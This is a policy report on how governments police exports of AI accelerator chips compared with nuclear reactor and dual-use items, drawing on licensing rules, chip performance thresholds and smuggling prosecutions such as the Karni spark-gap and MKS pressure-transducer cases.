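# Export enforcement for mass-market AI chips and for specialized nuclear items

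## How export enforcement works, and what makes a good easy or hard to police

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technical know-how may leave its territory, and which countries and buyers may have them. Governments use them mainly to keep weapons, and the means to make them, away from particular states and groups. Export enforcement includes reviewing license applications, visiting buyers, stopping shipments and prosecuting people who lie about where a good is going. In the United States, much of this work falls to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency that licenses and polices exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

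Governments developed most export enforcement tools during the Cold War and the decades after it, largely to slow the spread of nuclear and other weapons. Since October 2022, the United States has applied the same tools to the advanced chips that train and run AI models.

### One order, from inquiry to delivery

When an American server maker receives an order for fifty AI servers from a data-center company abroad, it first checks the control list, a catalogue of items whose export the government restricts. Each entry on the American list has a number and a set of technical parameters. Advanced chips fall under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. The entry and the destination together determine whether the sale needs an export license, which is government permission for a specific export to a specific buyer for a stated use. Under the chip rules, the buyer's ownership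 can matter as much as its location. A data center in a third country can face the restrictions meant for China if its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, is headquartered in China.

Next the maker checks the buyer's name against the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties to whom exports need a license, which BIS usually refuses. Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decide whom to add, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The list stops a listed company only when that company buys under its own name or one that BIS or the seller can connect to it.

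If the sale needs a license, the maker applies to BIS, which reviews the application with Defense, Energy and State. BIS must decide within 90 days or refer it to the President, and agencies that disagree can appeal through a series of committees. The average application took 62 days in 2025, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial" the applicant must give reviewers reasons to approve, while under "case-by-case review" they start out neutral.

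Reviewers who doubt the buyer can ask for a pre-license check, in which officials visit the company before any goods ship to see whether it exists and has the premises and business it described. In a post-shipment verification, officials visit after delivery to see whether the servers are where the buyer promised to put them. Both visits are end-use checks, and BIS carries out far more post-shipment verifications than pre-license checks. An inspector who finds the servers missing can get the buyer put on a list and its next license refused, but can't stop a diversion that has already happened.

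Suppose the same customer also orders industrial pumps that are on no list. Under a catch-all control, the exporter needs a license for an unlisted item if it knows, or the government tells it, that the item is meant for a forbidden use. American law counts deliberate ignorance as knowledge. GAO notes that the October 2022 chip rules contain a control of this type for items bound for supercomputers in China. A catch-all can cover any item a company exports, but it depends on the exporter or the government knowing the intended use, so an exporter that honestly believes a false story breaks no rule by shipping the pumps.

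The restrictions still apply after delivery. American rules cover re-export to another country and, for many items, transfer to a new owner in the same country. If the data-center company sells ten of its servers to a firm across the border, that sale may need a license too, even if no American takes part in it or knows about it. Diversion means moving a good from its declared buyer, place or use to a forbidden one, and most enforcement cases involve it.

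### How the rules measure a chip

A control list needs exact entries. For a centrifuge, a description of the parts will do. Chips come in many models and improve every year, so BIS draws the line by speed. Its 2022 rule used a measure called "bits x TOPS", for trillions of operations per second, and exporters objected that the industry had no agreed meaning of "operation". BIS accepted the point, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the measure with total processing performance, or TPP:

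TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and AI models consist largely of such steps. The formula includes a factor of 2 because each step contains two operations. The rate is the chip's theoretical peak, and if a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

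Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, serves as an example. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from a research group that tracks the AI industry, gives its peak speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure already counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so the 2 is inside it:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

With 16-bit numbers the H100 runs at half the speed, 989.5 trillion operations per second, and 989.5 × 16 again gives 15,832. The newer H200 has more memory but the same peak speed, and so the same TPP. Regulators can base export rules on TPP. In January 2026, for instance, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set a TPP limit of 21,000 and a limit on memory speed for chips that may receive case-by-case review for export to China.

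TPP is useful because a seller can calculate it from a data sheet before taking an order. But it measures only the chip, and graphics cards for video games do the same arithmetic, so the fastest of them can exceed a threshold meant for data center chips. A machine that contains a controlled chip is also controlled. Exporters asked BIS to exempt computers with only one such chip, but BIS refused, reasoning that people could then evade the rule by building chips into larger products.

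### Three classes of goods

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their nuclear export rules, keeps two lists. Its trigger list covers items made specially for nuclear use, such as a reactor's pressure vessel or the rotor of a gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas to enrich it. Exporting such an item "triggers" a requirement for international safeguards, under which inspectors account for the buyer's nuclear material.

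The group's second list covers nuclear dual-use items, which have ordinary industrial uses but could also help make nuclear material or weapons. One is the triggered spark gap, a very fast high-voltage switch. Hospitals use it in machines that break up kidney stones, but it can also fire the detonators of a nuclear weapon. Another is the pressure transducer, a gauge that turns pressure into an electrical signal and is used in both chip factories and enrichment plants.

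Mass-market goods are sold in large numbers, through resellers, to buyers the maker does not know individually. Gaming graphics cards are a plain example. AI accelerators, the processors built for the arithmetic of AI models, fit this definition less neatly, since one H100 costs around $25,000 and the largest customers are famous companies. This report treats them as mass-market because other customers often buy them through intermediaries. By a 2023 estimate that Epoch AI cites, Nvidia's own packaged servers brought in only about 20% of its data-center revenue, and firms such as Dell and Supermicro assembled or sold most of the rest. The chip's maker is often two or three sales away from its user. "Mass-market" describes how a good is sold and has no legal force. In law, an H200 is a listed dual-use item, as many machine tools are.

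### Five features that decide how hard the policing is

A good is easier to police when it has few legitimate buyers, because strangers stand out. Governments and vendors know nearly everyone who could have a reason to buy a reactor vessel, so an unfamiliar name is a warning sign. Graphics card sellers deal with customers they don't know all day, so an unfamiliar name gives them little reason for suspicion.

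A smuggler's cover story also has to fit the normal size of an order. An eight-chip server is an ordinary purchase for a university laboratory, so a smuggler can acquire a thousand chips through 125 such orders without any one invoice looking odd. A smuggler can't acquire a reactor through a series of small, ordinary orders.

Where a resale market exists, goods pass to people who never dealt with the maker, signed no promise about end use and may not know that the goods are subject to export controls. A buyer whose machines are missing can also give the innocent explanation that he sold them.

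An inspector can return to check an item that stays in one place. A reactor vessel sits inside a concrete building for decades, but two people with a van can move a server containing AI chips in an afternoon. A forbidden user in another country can also rent the server over the internet, without moving it.

The last feature is whether outside officials can detect how a good is used. Satellites can pick up the heat from a working power reactor, and safeguards inspectors can swab an enrichment plant for uranium particles. A large data center's cooling equipment and power lines indicate its size, but overhead photographs can't show whose model is running inside.

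| Feature | Reactor vessel (trigger list) | Pressure transducer (nuclear dual-use) | AI accelerator (mass-market) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate buyers | Few, nearly all known to governments | Many factories and laboratories | Cloud companies, universities, start-ups, resellers |
| Normal order | One, built to order | A few to some hundreds | One server to many thousands of chips |
| Resale market | Practically none | Distributors and used-equipment dealers | Active |
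| Stays in one place | Yes, for decades | Usually, inside a larger machine | Easy to move, and usable from afar |
| Use visible from outside | Largely | Hardly | The site sometimes, the work inside no |

In *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) ask more broadly whether a technology is suited to control at all, and two of their seven considerations overlap with these features. They argue that the more widely a technology has spread, the more parties must cooperate to control it. They also argue that a large civilian market makes it harder to write rules that block open sales to adversaries without also cutting companies' profits and encouraging illicit sales.

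However, another of their considerations favors chip controls. Governments may be able to control a physical product at a chokepoint if few suppliers make its critical parts, and AI chips have one of the narrowest chokepoints in industry. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Counting accelerators as they leave the factory would be fairly easy, but keeping track of them once they are dispersed is hard.

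### How many accelerators are sold each year

No public register counts AI accelerators. The median figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Production*, from January 2026, add up to about 10.2 million in the four quarters to September 2025, the last full year in the data. The total covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and excludes gaming cards.

For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI started from reported revenue, split it among chip models using the companies' comments to investors, and divided by estimated prices. Its estimates for Google come from the revenue of Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, and those for Amazon and Huawei come from one company disclosure and analysts' reports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model had produced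 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so the first estimate was close and the second about 15% low. Most of the estimates for individual chip models and quarters could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

Enforcement officers have to worry about fewer than 10 million chips. Google and Amazon mostly kept their 4.5 million in their own data centers, and Huawei's 0.7 million are Chinese products. The remaining 5 million or so, from Nvidia and AMD, went to outside customers. Many of those never left the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts the American share of all AI computing power since 2022 at 72%.

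The 2026 total is probably higher. *AI Server Industry Analysis-2Q26* (2026), by the market research firm TrendForce, forecast nearly 2.8 million AI servers for the year, up about 30%, and most such servers hold several chips. Computing power has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, faster than the number of servers, so newer diverted chips are worth more to their new owners than earlier ones were.

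### Numbers, staff or political choice

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. The wide range shows how hard smuggled chips are to track, since an estimate of smuggled reactors could not be that uncertain.

Chip exports can be hard to police because there are too many chips and buyers, because the agency has too few inspectors or too little money, or because a government decides to let goods go. This report uses the ten cases, from reactor equipment to rented data centers, to assess how much of the difficulty comes from the number of goods and buyers, and how much from staff, money or political choice.

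The explanations predict different things. If the problem is the number of goods, a tool that works on a hundred reactors should fail on a million graphics cards no matter who runs it, and doubling the staff would only double the very small share of goods inspected. If the problem is a lack of staff and money, the same tool should work noticeably better after a budget increase. If the problem is political choice, there should be records of approved licenses and changed review policies.

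Some of that record is already public. BIS counts more than 2,100 licenses that the Biden administration granted for companies on the Entity List, most of them for the Chinese firms SMIC and Huawei, compared with 16 in the last three quarters of 2025. The agency published the comparison to make its current leadership look good, and license counts don't show which exports did harm. Still, it is hard to explain so wide a gap by the number of chips in the world. The January 2026 rule on the H200 was a similar change in the other direction, since it eased the review policy for a chip whose TPP had not changed.

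Where nuclear controls work better than chip controls, it may be partly because rival powers shared an interest in them, and not only because nuclear goods are rarer. Gallagher and colleagues find that even during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and that their cooperative arrangements proved more stable than attempts to deny rivals conventional military technology. The United States and China have no comparable agreement about AI chips.

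## Reactor and enrichment equipment: licensing under the nuclear trigger list

In May 1974 India set off a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. International inspectors had no right to track the plutonium. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, published the group's first common rules as INFCIRC/254. Part 1 of that document now contains the trigger list.

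Those first rules required buyers to physically protect nuclear material and accept limits on passing it on, according to *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, a guide from VERTIC, a London treaty-verification organization. In the IAEA's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2003), suppliers agree to approve a transfer only upon "formal governmental assurance", so a promise from the company that will run the equipment isn't enough without one from the buyer's government.

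The guidelines describe trigger-list items as "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. The American version for reactors, the *Illustrative List of Nuclear Reactor Equipment Under NRC Export Licensing Authority* in the Code of Federal Regulations, has eleven entries, from the pressure vessel that holds the core to a final entry for any other component especially designed for a reactor. It excludes a valve that would fit any chemical plant, even if a reactor operator buys it. This wording keeps the list short and means the purpose of an order is usually clear, but it also leaves out nearly all the general-purpose machinery a country would need to make such equipment itself.

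### Six pumps for a Chinese power station

On February 20, 2025, the American manufacturer Curtiss-Wright asked to export six reactor coolant pumps, which push water through a reactor's core, to the Sanmen nuclear power station in China. Four were for Unit 4, then under construction, and two were replacements, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Curtiss-Wright Corporation; Export License Application* (2025). The NRC, which regulates civilian nuclear power in the United States, licenses exports of trigger-list equipment, while BIS handles only the nuclear dual-use items.

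The Code of Federal Regulations' *Export and Import of Nuclear Equipment and Material*, known as Part 110, treats four components as equivalent to a whole reactor: the pressure vessel, the primary coolant pump, the complete control rod system and the machine that refuels some reactors while they run. An application to export six of these pumps therefore goes through the same review as an application to export a power reactor. The definition excludes steam turbines, which non-nuclear power stations also use.

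The applicant must name every foreign company that will handle the goods, the plant that will use them, their value, and the dates of the first and last shipments. The license covers only items that the named plant needs. The NRC posts the application online and, for a major component, publishes a notice in the Federal Register. Anyone then has 30 days to comment or request a hearing. BIS, by law, keeps its license applications confidential. For the Sanmen pumps, the notice appeared 57 days after the application arrived, nearly as long as BIS takes on average to finish an entire case.

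The State Department collects the views of Energy, Defense and Commerce. Under the U.S. Code's *Export licensing procedures*, the NRC may not license a reactor or a major component until the Secretary of State reports the executive branch's judgment that the export will not be "inimical" to the common defense and security. The NRC's commissioners, who are presidential appointees, then review the application themselves. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, they must deny a license that the executive branch does not support. If the executive branch supports the license but the commissioners can't make the findings the law requires, the application goes to the President.

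The licensing criteria apply to the buyer's country as well as the buyer, whereas an Entity List listing affects one company. The United States must already have an agreement for cooperation with the buyer's government, a treaty-like text that sets terms for nuclear trade. The equipment may not contribute to a nuclear explosive, and no one may move it to another country without American consent. Where safeguards apply, they extend to any plutonium the equipment helps produce, however many years later. A country without nuclear weapons must also have safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear work, including plants unrelated to the sale. If the President finds that such a country has tested a nuclear device or broken its safeguards agreement, American nuclear exports to that country stop unless he waives the rule.

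Waiting for a foreign government's assurances can delay exports of even small parts. In July 2015 Curtiss-Wright applied to send valves, instruments and spare parts to reactors at Qinshan, another Chinese site. The license "was never issued due to incomplete government-to-government assurances" from China's atomic energy authority, the company wrote in its amended *Application for NRC Export or Import License, Amendment, Renewal, or Consent Request(s)*, filed in 2019. The new version dropped one of the two original end users and listed a Shanghai sales agent that would buy, hold and resell the parts. Nuclear equipment can therefore pass through middlemen too, but this agent could resell only to the plant named in the application, and the Chinese government had to vouch for the arrangement.

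A separate Energy Department regulation, Part 810, covers nuclear technology and technical help. Curtiss-Wright's engineers, for example, need the department's permission to explain to a Chinese manufacturer how to build a reactor coolant pump. The department applies a presumption of denial to new technology transfers to China after January 1, 2018, and to any transfer to China General Nuclear, a state-owned company under indictment in the United States.

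### How many licenses, and how long they take

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects 64 applications a year, according to its *Information Collection* (2025). That figure includes imports, radioactive sources, renewals and amendments, so new exports of reactor equipment are only part of it. The NRC had earlier estimated 120 applicants a year. One branch of the agency handles all of this work.

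Applications to export reactors and major components have serial numbers that begin with XR. An application for a research reactor in Malaysia, filed in January 1977, was XR-125, and the application for the Sanmen pumps was XR179. If the numbers run in sequence, the NRC received 54 more applications in the 48 years after the Malaysian one. The last before Sanmen, XR178, was in October 2015. Much of the trade between new applications takes place under amended older licenses. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2024) gave notice that Westinghouse wanted to extend the expiry date of one license from 2015 to 2035.

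Exporters can ship minor reactor components to 35 friendly destinations, including Austria and Taiwan, under a general license, so they file no application and report their shipments once a year. To prevent someone from buying a reactor in pieces, the rules require a full license once the parts would add up to an essentially complete reactor. BIS can't easily apply such a rule to AI servers, because a cluster has no fixed list of parts that would make it complete.

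Processing times vary widely. An older comparison of national systems by the law firm Pillsbury found that the NRC usually took a year or more to license the first export of a reactor, and that the Energy Department took from six months to well over a year for technology exports. The Malaysian application took far longer, reaching the commissioners in December 1980, nearly four years after General Atomic filed it (Dircks 1980, *Approval of a Proposed License to Export a Research Reactor to Malaysia*). The NRC has 60 days to act once the executive branch delivers its judgment, and the deadline in that document implies that this period began around October 30, 1980. The application had therefore spent more than three and a half years waiting for other parts of the government and, probably, for foreign assurances. Congress also rewrote the law on nuclear exports in 1978, while the application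 was pending.

The NRC can act faster on exports to a familiar customer. In 2022 it amended an existing license for coolant pumps at Sanmen and Haiyang without waiting for the 30-day public notice period to end, as Habighorst recorded in *Issuance of License Without Waiting for Expiration of 30 Days Public Notice*.

Reviewers can spend months examining each buyer thoroughly because the market is small. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 member governments, including Russia and China, and many of them export no reactor equipment. About 30 countries run a little over 400 power reactors in total, and only a few forges in the world can make a large pressure vessel.

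### Why safeguards work as a permanent end-use check

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorizes exports but "does not track the actual amount of material or equipment exported", according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About Export-Import Licensing*. Countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must put all their nuclear material under safeguards, and IAEA inspectors provide the continuing check by verifying what these countries declare.

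At a typical power reactor, the operator reports every fuel assembly that arrives or leaves. Inspectors count the assemblies, seal the reactor's cover and point cameras at the pool where spent fuel cools. If someone opens the reactor between visits, a broken seal or the camera footage will show it. A large reactor produces more than 200 kilograms of plutonium a year in its fuel, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a first bomb. For spent fuel, the agency has traditionally aimed to detect a diversion of that size within three months.

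Inspectors track the nuclear fuel, so they don't need to check the serial numbers of pumps. Pumps and vessels are of no use without fuel, and the operator has to bring in more every year or two for as long as the reactor runs. An AI server needs only electricity, which isn't tracked the way nuclear fuel is, and a BIS post-shipment verification is usually a single visit. The buyer's country accepts inspectors as a condition of having nuclear power, so the exporting government doesn't have to negotiate access for each sale.

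International inspection is a weaker check in China. The NPT requires safeguards on exports to countries without nuclear weapons, but China is one of the treaty's five recognized nuclear-weapon states and accepts inspections only at sites it volunteers. In 2015 a US government assessment for Congress raised the concern that China could use the sealed pumps of the Westinghouse AP1000, the reactor type built at Sanmen, in its naval reactor program. Inspectors who count fuel at a power station would not notice if engineers copied a pump. For such sales, as for AI chips, the United States depends mostly on its freedom to refuse the next license, US intelligence and Beijing's written assurances.

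Safeguards also covered only what a country declared, which mattered a great deal in Iraq.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and let IAEA inspectors into Tuwaitha, its main declared nuclear site, near Baghdad. They visited about twice a year and found nothing wrong with the material they checked. After the 1991 Gulf War, teams authorized by the UN Security Council to go anywhere found a secret weapons program that had employed thousands of people. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had no right to enter.

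Iraq had worked on two main ways to enrich uranium. One used huge magnets to separate the isotopes, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned as wasteful. Few export officials considered it a practical way to make a bomb, and the trigger list then had no detailed entries for its equipment. The other was the gas centrifuge, for which Iraq recruited German engineers with experience of the European enrichment program. Finished centrifuges were on the list, so Iraq bought equipment and materials to make them, including machine tools and high-strength steel from European firms that sold the same products to ordinary industry.

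A gap in the list explains only part of this. In 1987 Iraqi interests took control of Matrix Churchill, a machine-tool maker in Coventry, England. Britain required export licenses for the company's tools, and ministers, who wanted the trade, granted them although intelligence reports indicated that Iraqi arms factories would use the tools. Customs officers later prosecuted three of the company's executives for misdescribing the goods. The trial collapsed in November 1992, after a former minister, Alan Clark, conceded in court that the government had known about the military use.

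The controls slowed Iraq's program. After roughly a decade of effort, Iraq had not enriched enough uranium for one weapon when the war began. Gallagher and colleagues judge that denying technology has generally slowed determined governments but rarely stopped them, and that it has pushed some of them to develop the technology at home. Because the war ended Iraq's program, it is unknown whether the controls would have stopped it.

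### The dual-use list and the Additional Protocol

The Nuclear Suppliers Group held its first full meeting since the late 1970s in The Hague in March 1991, within weeks of the end of the Gulf War. In Warsaw the next year, its members agreed on the dual-use list. The United Nations' *Guidelines for transfers on nuclear-related dual-use equipment, material and related technology* (1992) records the agreed rules as the "Warsaw guidelines". They became Part 2 of INFCIRC/254, alongside the trigger list.

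The new list could not rely on the phrase "especially designed" for goods such as lathes, so many of its entries specify performance instead, such as how accurately a machine positions its cutting tool or how much stress a steel withstands before it breaks. As with the TPP limits for chips, buyers can use a numerical threshold to choose a model that falls just under it. The drafters keep having to adjust the wording. In July 2023, for instance, the Nuclear Suppliers Group narrowed an entry on catalysts for making heavy water to "wet-proofed" ones, according to its *Explanation and Comparison Table of Changes*.

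The conditions of sale are also lighter for dual-use items. A trigger-list export to a country without nuclear weapons requires safeguards and a formal assurance from that country's government. For a dual-use item, the end user signs a statement of where and how it will be used, and the exporting government weighs the risk. Members also tell one another which licenses they refuse, so that a buyer turned down in Germany can't simply place the same order in Japan. Much stricter conditions would have been impractical, because governments could not exchange formal diplomatic assurances each time a car-parts factory bought a lathe.

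In 1997 the IAEA's member states responded to the discovery of Iraq's undeclared nuclear program by approving a model Additional Protocol, an optional supplement to a country's safeguards agreement. More than 140 countries now have one in force. The protocol gives inspectors short-notice access to places where a country has declared no nuclear material, and lets them take environmental samples there. It also requires governments to report exports of listed nuclear equipment, and to confirm imports if the IAEA asks.

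American exporters file these reports with BIS every quarter under Part 110. The IAEA can then compare them with what the receiving country has declared. If one government reports shipping a pressure vessel and the buyer's government has declared no new reactor, inspectors have reason to ask where the vessel went. The protocol's equipment list covers specially designed nuclear goods, so the reports would still not include a machine tool of the type Iraq bought. Exporters also do not report goods they shipped illegally.

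### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the British-Dutch-German enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, which bought many of the parts in Europe. In 1978 a British company sold Pakistan inverters, which control the speed of electric motors, for what the buyers described as a textile mill. Textile mills use inverters, and British rules did not yet restrict their export. Britain tightened its rules after a member of parliament asked about the sale, and Pakistan's agents began ordering inverter components instead.

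From the late 1980s Khan and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered a complete enrichment plant of some 10,000 centrifuges. By then the network had its own manufacturing. A factory in Malaysia machined aluminum centrifuge parts for a trading company in Dubai, and the factory's owner later said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003 American, British, German and Italian officials had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to an Italian port, where they removed thousands of these parts. Libya gave up its weapons program two months later.

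Unlike in Iraq's case, the parts aboard the *BBC China* were made for centrifuges, the type of item the trigger list describes. A better list would not have helped, because Malaysia was not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and did not pass a comprehensive export-control law until 2010. The factory had no license to apply for, and no official had a duty to ask what the parts were. The breakthrough came from American and British intelligence services, which had followed the network for years and had a source inside it.

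In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports of goods related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Each country still writes and enforces its own law, and many took years to do so. Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in 1998, more than two decades after Khan came home with centrifuge designs. Libya, which had money and a supplier but few engineers, never ran an enrichment plant.

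## Spark gaps and pressure transducers: nuclear-use parts with ordinary customers

Khan's network had its own factory for centrifuge parts, but a weapons program also needs goods that hospitals and industrial plants buy. A smuggler can order these from the regular manufacturer under a false story. The story is more believable for pressure transducers than for triggered spark gaps, because a chip factory may use hundreds of transducers and a hospital seldom needs a new spark gap. In the 2000s smugglers ordered both from companies in Massachusetts. Federal agents learned of the spark gap order within weeks and had the goods disabled before they shipped. The transducers left the country under genuine export licenses for about five years.

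### Two hundred spark gaps for a hospital in Soweto

A triggered spark gap is a switch with two main electrodes separated by a gas. A small pulse to a third electrode makes the gas conduct, and a large current jumps the gap within microseconds. In a lithotripter, the machine that breaks up kidney stones, the discharge creates the shock wave. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list covers spark gaps that meet thresholds for delay and peak current, but medical switches can meet them too, so officials have to judge the buyer.

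Asher Karni, an Israeli businessman in Cape Town, imported electronics through his company, Top-Cape. His customers included Humayun Khan, an Islamabad dealer who supplied Pakistan's military and was no relation of A. Q. Khan. In June 2003 Khan asked him for spark gaps made by PerkinElmer in Salem, Massachusetts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *South African resident sentenced for trafficking in nuclear detonators* (2005). PerkinElmer's French sales representative told Karni that he would need an American license and would have to certify that the spark gaps would stay in South Africa and have no nuclear use.

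Karni at first declined the order. *The Middleman* (2005), a Mother Jones magazine investigation of the case, quotes Khan's June 17 reply calling the order a "genuinely medical requirement". Nine hours later Karni answered, "WILL DO."

Karni then went through a broker in Secaucus, New Jersey, who could order from PerkinElmer inside the United States. The domestic order needed no export license, and neither did shipping spark gaps to South Africa for medical use. BIS would almost certainly have refused a license for Pakistan, but nobody applied. Karni's office told the broker that the end user was Baragwanath Hospital in Soweto, the biggest public hospital in Africa. No correspondence showed that the hospital had asked for any spark gaps.

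The quantity was the least plausible part of the story. Mother Jones reports that a spark gap in a lithotripter can fire hundreds of thousands of times. One treatment takes roughly 3,000 shocks, so a spark gap that lasts for 300,000 firings can treat about 100 patients, and 200 spark gaps can treat about 20,000. A hospital that treated 500 kidney-stone patients a year would need about 40 years to use them up.

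The market is small enough that officials can follow every item. When Iraq's health ministry asked for spark gaps for its hospitals in the 1990s, the IAEA confirmed the use of each one. An agency spokesman told Mother Jones that the Iraqis could get a new spark gap only by sending back the old one.

Even so, a tip exposed Karni, not the size of the order. No official reviewed the order, because the declared sale to South Africa needed no license and Karni hid the onward shipment to Pakistan, which did need one. He also had the broker split the order into three shipments of 66 or 67. In July 2003 an anonymous source in South Africa told American agents about the deal, and kept sending them details through the autumn. Seema Gahlaut, a specialist in export controls at the University of Georgia, told Mother Jones that without the tip there was a fifty-fifty chance nobody would ever have discovered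 Karni's deals. The quantity helped once agents were looking, since hospital use could not plausibly explain it.

PerkinElmer agreed to disable the switches before they shipped, so agents could safely let them go. In October 2003 agents tracked the first 66 from the United States to Cape Town, then through the United Arab Emirates to Pakistan, which proved where Karni was sending them. If agents had seized the switches in New Jersey, Karni could still have claimed they were for Soweto.

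On December 11, 2003, American agents searched the broker's offices while South African police searched Karni's. Agents arrested Karni on New Year's Day 2004 at Denver airport, where he had landed for a skiing holiday. He pleaded guilty to five felonies that September. The sentencing guidelines called for 87 to 108 months in prison, but he had helped the investigators, and in August 2005 the judge gave him 36 months.

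A grand jury indicted Khan in April 2005, but he was in Pakistan. Law enforcement officials had complained anonymously to the *Los Angeles Times* that the State Department was keeping agents from going there to interview him, for fear of offending an ally in the war on terror. If they were right, diplomatic concerns limited this part of the case more than a shortage of staff did.

Karni also supplied Khan with Tektronix oscilloscopes, though this business drew less attention. Oscilloscopes are laboratory instruments that display electrical signals. Almost any electronics company might order one, but they can also help in testing nuclear weapons and missile systems, and exporters needed a license to send these models to Pakistan. In March 2003 Karni bought one from a firm in New York State, had it sent to Cape Town and shipped it on to Pakistan. In August he did the same with two more. According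 to the U.S. Department of Justice's account, nobody stopped any of the three, although by August agents already knew about the spark gaps.

### How an employee in Shanghai obtained the licenses

Pressure transducers have many more buyers. In the relevant type, a thin metal diaphragm bends as the pressure changes, and a circuit turns the movement into an electrical signal. Chip makers use these gauges to hold a near-vacuum steady while adding or etching away thin layers of material. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, also lists vacuum furnaces, freeze-drying and medical devices among the uses of a related gauge. Operators of enrichment plants use the transducers to monitor the uranium gas in the centrifuges.

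Entry 2B230 of the American control list covers transducers that measure absolute pressure, meaning pressure compared with a perfect vacuum. They must also reach a set accuracy and have sensing parts made of aluminum, nickel or other materials that resist the corrosive uranium gas. A tire gauge isn't covered because it compares the air in the tire with the air outside. Many gauges for chip factories are covered, partly because some gases used in chip making are also corrosive. A U.S. Department of Energy guide lists nine names that sellers use for the controlled gauges, from "capacitance manometer" to "pressure transmitter", so a customs officer can't identify them by the name on the invoice.

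Fewer than ten companies in the world make pressure transducers suitable for enrichment plants, according to Ian Stewart of King's College London in *The Chinese Smuggler and the Iran Deal* (The Diplomat, 2016). That should make them easy to control at the factory. One maker, MKS Instruments of Andover, Massachusetts, needed a license to ship them to China and could not ship them to Iran at all.

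When MKS sold transducers in China, a salesperson in its Shanghai office named the customer on an internal order. Headquarters in Andover used that name to apply for a license, then shipped the goods to Shanghai for delivery. BIS therefore relied on MKS, and ultimately on the salesperson, to identify the buyer. Stewart writes that in some cases the US government seems to have let the Shanghai office hold transducers in stock, probably because the company had a good record on export controls.

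Qiang Hu became sales manager of MKS's Shanghai office in 2008. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Charged with Illegal Export of Sensitive Technology to China* (2012), prosecutors accused him and others of using fraudulent licenses from 2007 onward to send thousands of transducers to buyers whom BIS had not approved. According to prosecutors, the group used licenses that belonged to real MKS customers but delivered the goods to someone else. They also obtained licenses in the name of a front company they had set up mainly for that purpose.

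Export Law Blog's *PRC Citizen Arrested For Manometer Exports* (2012), export lawyer Clif Burns's summary of a federal agent's affidavit, explains the first method more fully. Some customers had not bought all the transducers their licenses allowed. If BIS had licensed 100 transducers for a factory that took only 60, Hu could order the other 40 in the factory's name and sell them elsewhere without exceeding the licensed total. One of the front companies, Shanghai Racy System Integration, received $4.5 million worth of transducers.

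Agents arrested Hu on May 22, 2012, when he came to Massachusetts for a business meeting. He pleaded guilty in October 2013, and in July 2014 a judge sentenced him to 34 months in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Summary of Major U.S. Export Enforcement, Economic Espionage, Trade Secret* (2014) puts the value of the illegal exports at more than $6.5 million. MKS was not a target of the investigation and told The Blaze in a statement that it was cooperating (*Chinese Employee At U.S. Firm Charged With Exporting Material*, 2012). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Denying Export Privileges* (2016) barred Hu from any trade in goods covered by the bureau's export rules until July 2024.

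### From Shanghai to Natanz

Some of the transducers went to Iran's enrichment program. Sihai Cheng, a trader in Shanghai, had sold Chinese-made parts to an Iranian importer, Seyed Jamili, since 2005. In February 2009 Jamili asked for better transducers than Chinese factories could supply. *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran*, from the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of weapons technology, notes that the Iranian buyer specified an exact MKS model.

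According to The Diplomat, MKS Shanghai's staff told Cheng that they couldn't sell to him directly, then referred him to another businessman who could get the goods. One employee set up two shell companies to act as buyers, and colleagues put the names of real Chinese firms on other orders. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Extradited Chinese National Guilty of Supplying Iran with Goods* describes how Cheng removed the transducers' serial numbers in Shanghai's free trade zone. He then sent the transducers to Tehran in small batches.

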